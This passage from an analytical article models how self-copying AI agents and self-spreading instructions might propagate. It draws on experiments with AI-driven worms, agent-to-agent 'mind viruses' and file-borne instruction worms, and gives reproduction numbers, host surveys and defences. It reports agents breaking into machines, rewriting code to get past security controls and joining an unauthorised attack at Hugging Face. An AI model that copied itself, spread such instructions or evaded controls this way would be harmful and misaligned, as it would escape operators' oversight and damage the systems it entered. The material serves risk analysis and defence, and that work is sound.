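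The targets were very weak, however. Each had a single planted flaw that was easy to exploit, and none had the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. All had suitable GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and the instruction specified the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test.

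The agents were also following an instruction to replicate. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a Toronto-led team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines. The longest chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

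Growing from one machine to about 20 in a week means doubling on average every day and a half or so, which is roughly 60 times as long as Code Red took. Code Red tried the same attack on every address, whereas this worm had to work out a separate one for each machine, which is slower but makes the worm much harder to stop by fixing one flaw.

Only machines with a GPU could run the model, so infected machines without one sent their queries to those that had one, which made the GPU machines hubs in the network. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, but disconnecting several GPU machines would probably have disabled many of the copies that depended on them.

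All 33 machines had a planted weakness, so the 62% is a share of vulnerable machines. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the same success rate would give about 6% of the network, and the worm would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't enter. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so the experiment doesn't show how long such a worm could run before defenders noticed it.

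### Instructions passed on in messages

Other experiments have followed text that spreads between agents without any transfer of model weights. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to persuade other agents to adopt them. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI.

In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and researchers infected one of them with an idea at the start. In the first network, the infected agent could message all the others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which was in contact with the rest. Adoption was much lower in the second network because the idea usually failed to get past the agent in the middle. However, the researchers had selected the messages for success in the first network, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of network shape.

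The other experiments tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only what they had written to files. Newly infected agents then met uninfected ones, and the chain continued for up to ten hops. If an infected agent passes the idea to each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others, because R, which is p times the number of contacts, is then above 1.

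For messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action, the success rate depended on where the infected agent had stored the message. It was 55% for agents that kept the message among the instructions they reload at every start, and 17% for agents that kept it elsewhere. Agents that reload the message, about 88% of those infected, therefore need about two contacts for each success, while the others need about six.

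However, the contacts have to be new and run a susceptible model. An agent in a tightly clustered network therefore needs more contacts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in these tests, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If agents meet at random and only a third of them run a susceptible model, each infected agent needs three times as many contacts. A mix of models would then protect agents much as a mix of operating systems protected phones.

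The message often changed as it spread. One text about American dominance in technology became, after several hops, a text about the software the agents were running on. The share of agents infected at each hop did not fall as the original idea faded, so the agents were increasingly passing on a different message. Anyone measuring R for an instruction therefore has to decide whether to count altered copies, since these may keep spreading after the original idea has died out.

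Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the message, so the warning raised the recovery rate as well as lowering transmission. Agents with a task also spread the ideas less, mostly because the task distracted them and they didn't pass the ideas on.

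The researchers then built a local imitation of Moltbook, where ideas had to spread through public posts, and the same methods failed to produce a successful idea. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The only moderate success, on one model, relied partly on conventional malicious software. The main experiments were probably more favourable to spread than most real settings, since the agents had little else to do when activated and could talk for ten or more turns.

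### Instructions carried in shared files

Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), every simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants were linked only by the files their users shared. An infected assistant remembered an instruction and wrote it into later files, which other assistants read. The largest simulations had 30 assistants and about 190 tasks, and started with three infected files. The researchers ran four models in three such settings, for a total of 12 runs.

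| Model | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Share of assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The early R values are based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants per model. For Kimi-K2.6, one assistant infected 19 others, and without it the early R would have been about 1.4.

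Transmission was very uneven. Of all infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. Some assistants were infected too late to pass the instruction on, but even among those infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in that run, so it would be sensible to check the files of the most widely read assistants first.

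This unevenness makes a new outbreak more likely to die out. With the pooled estimates (an early R of 1.66 and the unevenness fitted to the data), a single infected assistant in a large population would fail to start a lasting outbreak about 64% of the time. If every assistant had the same chance of infecting others, the figure would be about 33%. With three independent starting points, roughly a quarter of outbreaks should still fail. None of the 12 did, but the researchers had designed the file-sharing schedules to keep outbreaks from dying out. An R above 1 in these simulations is therefore weak evidence that R would be above 1 in an ordinary office.

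The number of infected assistants grew at a roughly constant rate of about one every two steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to how rarely uninfected assistants came across an infected file. In the smaller simulations, 18% to 55% of their reads involved an infected file, depending on the model, and 69% to 100% of those reads led to infection, so lack of contact limited the spread more than resistance did.

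Linear growth over 50 steps doesn't rule out exponential growth in a larger population. An R of 1.66 and a typical generation interval of 10 steps give a doubling time of about 14 steps. At that rate, three infected assistants would become about eight after 20 steps, and the simulations had between 8 and 13 by then. Only 30 assistants were available, so the curve had little room to bend upwards before it had to flatten.

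Files also kept spreading the instruction after an assistant had stopped. In one run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the file could still infect others.

In all these runs, an outside service restored the instruction's wording whenever an assistant passed a file through it. In a separate test without this service, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one infected file infected an average of 21% of assistants. The instruction was lost mainly because infected assistants left it out of new files, which happened in about a third of cases at the first hop and two thirds at the next two. The gradual change of wording seen in *Mind Viruses* mattered less.

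Susceptibility also depends on how hard an attacker looks for a wording that works. The researchers needed 109 trial runs to find one for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 to find one for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6 without finding one, so it may still be susceptible.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

The most alarming forecast comes from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They tested a self-spreading instruction on OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal AI agents, in 2,250 trials with five models. Between 40% and 84% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others in every round of interaction, and multiplied that number by the success rate to get an R of 2.0 to 4.2. In a population of 40,000 agents running the most susceptible model, infections would be close to their maximum after seven or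 eight rounds.

This R is not comparable with the 1.3 to 2.1 from the shared-file study, because it counts new infections per round, whereas the shared-file figure counts all the infections an assistant causes during the run. The projection assumes that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round, so an infection lasts 20 rounds on average. Over that time, an infected agent surrounded by uninfected ones would infect far more than four others.

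The projection also treats the network as homogeneous, so every infected agent keeps meeting a fresh sample of the population. If agents instead belong to closed groups of six and talk only within their group, an average success rate of 63% means the first agent infects about three of the other five in the first round. Those three then mostly meet agents that already have the instruction, and the outbreak stops at six. The projection would give about 70 infected agents after three rounds. Real networks lie between these extremes, and a few links between groups can let an outbreak spread much further.

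In the shared-file simulations, assistants had about six sharing partners on average. Multiplying six by the infection rates per infected file from the smaller simulations would give an R of about 4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the measured early values were 1.3 and 1.6. This overestimates R because partners shared files only occasionally, many of those files were clean, and several infected assistants often had the same partners.

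Zhang and colleagues measured real chains, but only up to five hops. Where the text stayed the same from agent to agent, 86% or 96% of hops succeeded, depending on the route. Where each agent had to write the message out again, 74% succeeded, and the wording became vaguer and less commanding. They expect slower spread in practice, because real channels are full of other messages and people may notice odd requests.

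Warnings worked less well in its tests than in *Mind Viruses*. The most specific warning lowered the success rate from 65% to 37%, which still gives 1.9 new infections per round with five contacts per round. The two studies used different messages and different agents, so a warning that makes agents nearly immune in one setting may not do so in another. Isolating the agents, so that changes to their instructions could not persist, stopped the spread completely. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had this setting switched on.

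Blocking the agents from running commands stopped the harmful action but barely reduced the spread. Such agents are like disease carriers without symptoms, and a survey that counts only visible damage would miss them.

### Evidence from outside the experiments

Nobody has published a growth curve for an instruction spreading among agents in ordinary use. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no sign of very successful spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that instructions that copy themselves into emails and files had emerged while it was training its models. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools.

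In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were already running, so participation grew through recruitment on the board rather than through copying.

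## Access, bandwidth and hosts in place of distance

Distance hardly mattered when a model copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in the Palisade experiment. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in the same region. This kind of spread has other limits, which depend on what is moving.

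### Weights, agent software and instructions

A copy that includes the model's weights can run without outside help. It needs a way into the new machine, enough disk space for the weights and a GPU with enough memory. The machine's owner can switch the copy off, and so can the hosting company if the machine is in a data centre. The developer of an openly available model can do very little to stop a copy once people have downloaded the model. Guan and colleagues stress that refusals and usage limits on a company's own servers would not affect their worm, which never contacts those servers.

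An agent's software, which gives a model its tools, instructions and memory, can also spread without the weights. It can run on a machine without a GPU, but it has to send its prompts to a model elsewhere. Some malware already queries language models while it runs, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) names two such families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. If a commercial provider runs the model, the provider can disable every copy that uses an account by blocking that account. Stolen accounts would weaken this control. The provider has no control if the prompts go to a hijacked machine, as they could in the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

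Instructions can spread between agents without a break-in or a new machine. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that they can spread through files without exploiting a flaw in a program's memory or in a network protocol. How far they spread depends on how many agents read the text and how many of those accept it. An agent's operator can delete the text, the platform that carries it can filter it out, and the model's provider can train the model to ignore it.

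Acceptance varies between models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents based on four models use Moltbook for 48 hours. The weaker models read posts without changing their instruction files, while MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote its file extensively. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly kept them.

The researchers then gave MiniMax's rewritten file to all four models, which made them slightly harder to deceive. For the most vulnerable model, the share of test attacks that succeeded fell from 53% to 33%. This is weak evidence because there were only 30 attacks, but it suggests that protective text could spread through the same channels as harmful text. Many of the popular posts on Moltbook were warnings about security.

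### Transfer times

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters is a 54-gigabyte file. Kimi-K2, the largest open model that Liu and colleagues tested, has a trillion parameters and would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits. Many people compress models to 4 bits per parameter, which cuts the size to a quarter. The table compares a fast data-centre link (1 gigabit per second) with a slow home upload (20 megabits per second).

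| What is sent | Size | Fast link | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 404 bytes | 3 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 9.3 days |

The Palisade chain took about 54 minutes per hop. If its 27-billion-parameter model was sent at 16 bits per parameter over a fast link, the transfer took about 7 of those minutes, and a link ten times faster would have saved little. For a trillion-parameter model, the transfer would take much longer than the rest of the hop.

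Air and colleagues report that some agents downloaded the weights to the new machine from the public website Hugging Face instead of sending their own copy. The speed then depends on the new machine's download link, and Hugging Face could in principle block the download.

### A simple model of copying

The following model is only an illustration. Each copy makes one attempt to copy itself in every interval τ, which covers the search for a target, the break-in, the transfer and the start-up. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and people remove copies at a rate μ (unrelated to the jump exponent μ in Hallatschek and Fisher's work). While there are plenty of suitable hosts, the number of copies n changes as

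dn/dt = (p/τ − μ) · n

The population grows if p/τ is greater than μ. Equivalently, the reproduction number R = p/(τμ) has to be above 1. If there are only H suitable hosts, and copies also waste attempts on hosts that already have one, then

dn/dt = [(p/τ) · (1 − n/H) − μ] · n

This is logistic growth, as in the Fisher–Skellam model, but without the movement term.

With a τ of 54 minutes and no removal, Palisade's success rates give these results for a single starting copy:

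| Success rate p | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours | Average survival needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.9 hours | 81 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.06 | 10 hours | 2 | 15 hours |

The inputs come from different tests. The 54 minutes is an average from the one successful chain, by Qwen3.6-27B. The same model succeeded in 33% of its runs against the first target, not counting refusals. The 6% comes from two larger models, which succeeded in 3 of 48 runs when each copy had to start the next attempt itself. Their true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 17%. All the targets were undefended and the agents already knew which machine to attack, so τ would probably be longer and p lower outside the laboratory.

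Palisade also published a simulator. According to The Decoder, it produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours using the results for Claude Opus, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes unlimited targets that are as easy to enter as the test machines. Palisade's measured success rates give anywhere from 2 to 13,000 copies after 12 hours.

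The worm that Guan and colleagues released on 33 machines spread at a roughly constant rate at first and then slowed, without the clear exponential phase of the model's curve. One possible reason is that all copies shared a pool of GPUs. If the pool was fully occupied, extra copies would not have produced extra attempts. The worm probably also infected the easiest machines first, which would have lowered p over time. But 33 machines allow only about five doublings, so the experiment is a weak test of exponential growth.

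### How many machines could run a copy

The closest evidence on the number of available hosts comes from surveys of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, which some owners leave open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed hosts over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity, and about 5,000 were both highly capable and online 87% of the time on average.

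Other counts are lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* identified 10,600 hosts with high confidence. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 25,000 in April 2026, using the same search that had found 1,139 in September 2025. Its author attributes part of this increase to better indexing by the search service, which can be mistaken for growth, as better searching can with the wetland plants in Québec.

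None of these surveys counts machines that a model could take over. An open Ollama server answers questions from strangers, so agent software running elsewhere could use it for reasoning, but a copy of the weights would still need a way to install itself there. Many of the machines may also be too weak to host a copy. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size in the SentinelLABS study, and 72% of the observed formats were 4-bit. At 4 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 7 gigabytes, about half as much as a 27-billion-parameter model.

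Internet surveys miss GPUs inside company networks, which a worm could reach after entering through another machine. Guan and colleagues used GPUs from classes that have sold in the millions over the past four years. In a separate test with physical GPUs, their worm set up its own working model on a new GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

A larger supply of hosts would prolong exponential growth only briefly. With a doubling time of 1.9 hours and no removal, one copy becomes 5,000 in about 23 hours and 175,000 in about 33. But scarce hosts take longer to find. If 5,000 suitable machines were scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, a copy trying four random addresses a second, like Code Red, would need about 2.5 days to find each one. A list of likely targets would shorten the search considerably.

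### How long a copy would survive

Kutscher reports that in investigations by the security company Mandiant, the median time between a break-in and its detection was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. If removal followed detection immediately and its daily chance stayed constant, a median of 14 days would give a removal rate μ of about 0.05 per day and an average survival of 20 days.

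| Time per attempt | R if p is 0.33 | R if p is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 178 | 32 |
| 54 minutes plus a 2.5-day search | 2.6 | 0.5 |

If the spread were as fast as in the laboratory, removal would hardly slow it before suitable hosts ran out. With the long search and the lower success rate, the population would die out. Whether an outbreak grows at all could therefore depend on how long it takes to find targets, which the experiments did not measure.

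Fourteen days may overestimate how long a self-copying model would go undetected. Mandiant's cases mostly involve human intruders, who often try to stay hidden, whereas a model that keeps a GPU busy might attract attention sooner. Guan and colleagues' prototype also left regular traces on the network, though it had no features for hiding. Air and colleagues point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, which is faster than people can usually respond.

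Removal would also be uneven. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can disable a machine on their premises, while security teams often have no authority over a computer in someone's home. The study could not identify the network type for roughly one host in five or six. A few neglected machines can keep R high. If nine out of ten hosts lose their copy after a day and the tenth keeps it for 100 days, the average survival is 10.9 days, nearly all of it due to the tenth host.

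### The hardware objection

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the most capable models could spread this way. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos would need too many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would also look suspicious, according to the article.

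The arithmetic supports this objection for very large models. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model need 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits they still need seven, not counting the extra memory used to run the model.

Guan and colleagues reply that a worm doesn't need such a model. They used an open model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and wrote software that supplied knowledge the model lacked. Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4, a closed model released in March 2026, both scored 33% on their task. They consider Qwen3.6-27B small enough to run on high-end consumer GPUs.

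The objection is therefore right about which models could spread, but it does not rule out spread by smaller ones. Smaller models make many mistakes. Only 44% of the attacks by Guan and colleagues' worm succeeded, and faulty attack code caused two thirds of the failures. The worm made up for this by retrying, which takes time and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

How suspicious a large transfer looks depends on the target. Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine where people run AI models. Such transfers would probably stand out more in a small firm with a single GPU workstation.

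Ordinary company networks may be a bigger obstacle to an AI worm than the size of the model. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, the security officer Trevor Horwitz says that security tools, old systems and inconsistent configurations make it harder for a worm to spread than in a laboratory. Guan and colleagues describe their network as a worst case because every machine could reach every other. They expect even basic separation between parts of a network to limit the worm substantially.

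### What carries over from the earlier models

The experiments were not designed to test ecological models, so the comparisons in this part are mostly inferences.

Of these models, diffusion applies least well to copies spreading between hosts. Its growth term has a clear equivalent in p/τ − μ, but its movement term does not, because a copy's next host is not usually the nearest one. Something like a front could reappear in a network divided into a chain of segments, where each segment can reach only the next. The front would then advance in steps, as it did through the row of woods in the earlier example.

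A dispersal kernel in kilometres also helps little in modelling computer worms. The closest case in Hallatschek and Fisher's theory is the limit in which long jumps are almost as common as short ones and growth becomes exponential. Researchers could instead define a kernel by administrative boundaries, with separate probabilities of spread within the same network segment, within the same company and to the rest of the internet. They would have to measure these probabilities for each kind of worm.

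Every successful copy resembles a satellite colony, but there is no main front for it to merge with. Distant spongy moth colonies deserve priority because they have longer to grow before the front arrives. That reason doesn't apply to copies, but removing them early still helps. With no other limits, removing a copy one day earlier prevents about 6,600 later copies if p is 0.33 and about five if p is 0.06.

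Allee effects depend on whether copies need each other. A copy with its own weights and GPU can reproduce alone, like an insect that does not need a mate. In the design used by Guan and colleagues, machines without a GPU stop working if they lose access to every machine that has one. If each GPU machine has an independent 20% chance of disconnection in a given week, a group with one has a 20% chance of failing that week, while a group with three has a 0.8% chance. Copies also share stolen passwords, so a larger population may break into new machines more easily. Both effects would increase growth per copy as the population grows, at least until hosts run short. It is unknown whether small groups would shrink, as they do under a strong Allee effect.

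A gravity model can drop distance by setting its exponent to zero and still keep its measure of attractiveness. The attractiveness of a machine would then depend on its GPU, its weaknesses and its connections. Infections could still cluster geographically, because exposed hosts are clustered. In the SentinelLABS study, Virginia had 18% of the exposed hosts in the United States, and Beijing had 30% of those in China. A worm that picked exposed hosts at random would therefore seem to favour both places.

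Effective distance suits the spread of instructions better than the spread of weights. Records of which agents read which files or messages would give the shares of traffic that the formula needs. But an agent that breaks into machines does not have to follow existing traffic, because a password found on one machine may open another that the first has never contacted. The arrival formula is still useful for showing how little time a cut in traffic may gain, since arrival time depends on the logarithm of traffic. With a growth rate of p/τ and p at 0.33, a tenfold cut along a route would delay arrival by only about six hours.

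Epidemic thresholds carry over well, but the role of hubs depends on what is spreading. One file can deliver an instruction to a thousand agents, so an agent whose output is widely read can cause many infections at once. A worm that needs nearly an hour for each break-in gains little from having a thousand reachable targets instead of ten. This resembles the model by Yang and colleagues in which every node makes the same number of contacts. Well-connected machines may be infected early by such a worm without spreading it any faster, although GPU machines that run inference for many others would still be important hubs.

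Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can break back into cleaned machines. Deleting a copy without fixing the weakness that let it in therefore makes the machine susceptible again, as in the SIS model.

### Choosing targets and sharing discoveries

Unlike seeds, copies of a worm can coordinate where they spread. In Guan and colleagues' system, a copy reserves a target before attacking it, and new copies learn which targets remain. This avoids much of the wasted effort that slows logistic growth. With a doubling time of 1.9 hours and no removal, a worm takes about 6 hours to spread from half of all suitable hosts to 90% if its copies choose targets at random. It takes about 1.6 hours if they divide the remaining hosts perfectly and all hosts are equally easy to enter.

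Copies can also share new information. Three extra machines in the experiment had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm's software retrieved public descriptions of these flaws, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. If all copies can use such information, p could rise for the whole population at once, whereas a useful trait in beetles or toads has to spread through reproduction.

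Guan and colleagues also saw the agent rewrite parts of its own code to get around local security controls. If copies inherited changes that helped them spread, selection could favour those versions, much as spatial sorting favours fast dispersers, though the experiment didn't test this.

Agents can also refuse, as they did in many of the Palisade runs. An ecological model could treat refusal as a lower birth rate, but that rate would change with the wording of the request. A value of p fitted to one set of instructions may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

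Defenders can also share discoveries. If an investigator finds a reliable sign of the worm on one machine, thousands of owners can search for it the same day. They would then remove many copies at once, much as a late frost kills caterpillars across a district, whereas the simple model assumes a constant removal rate μ.
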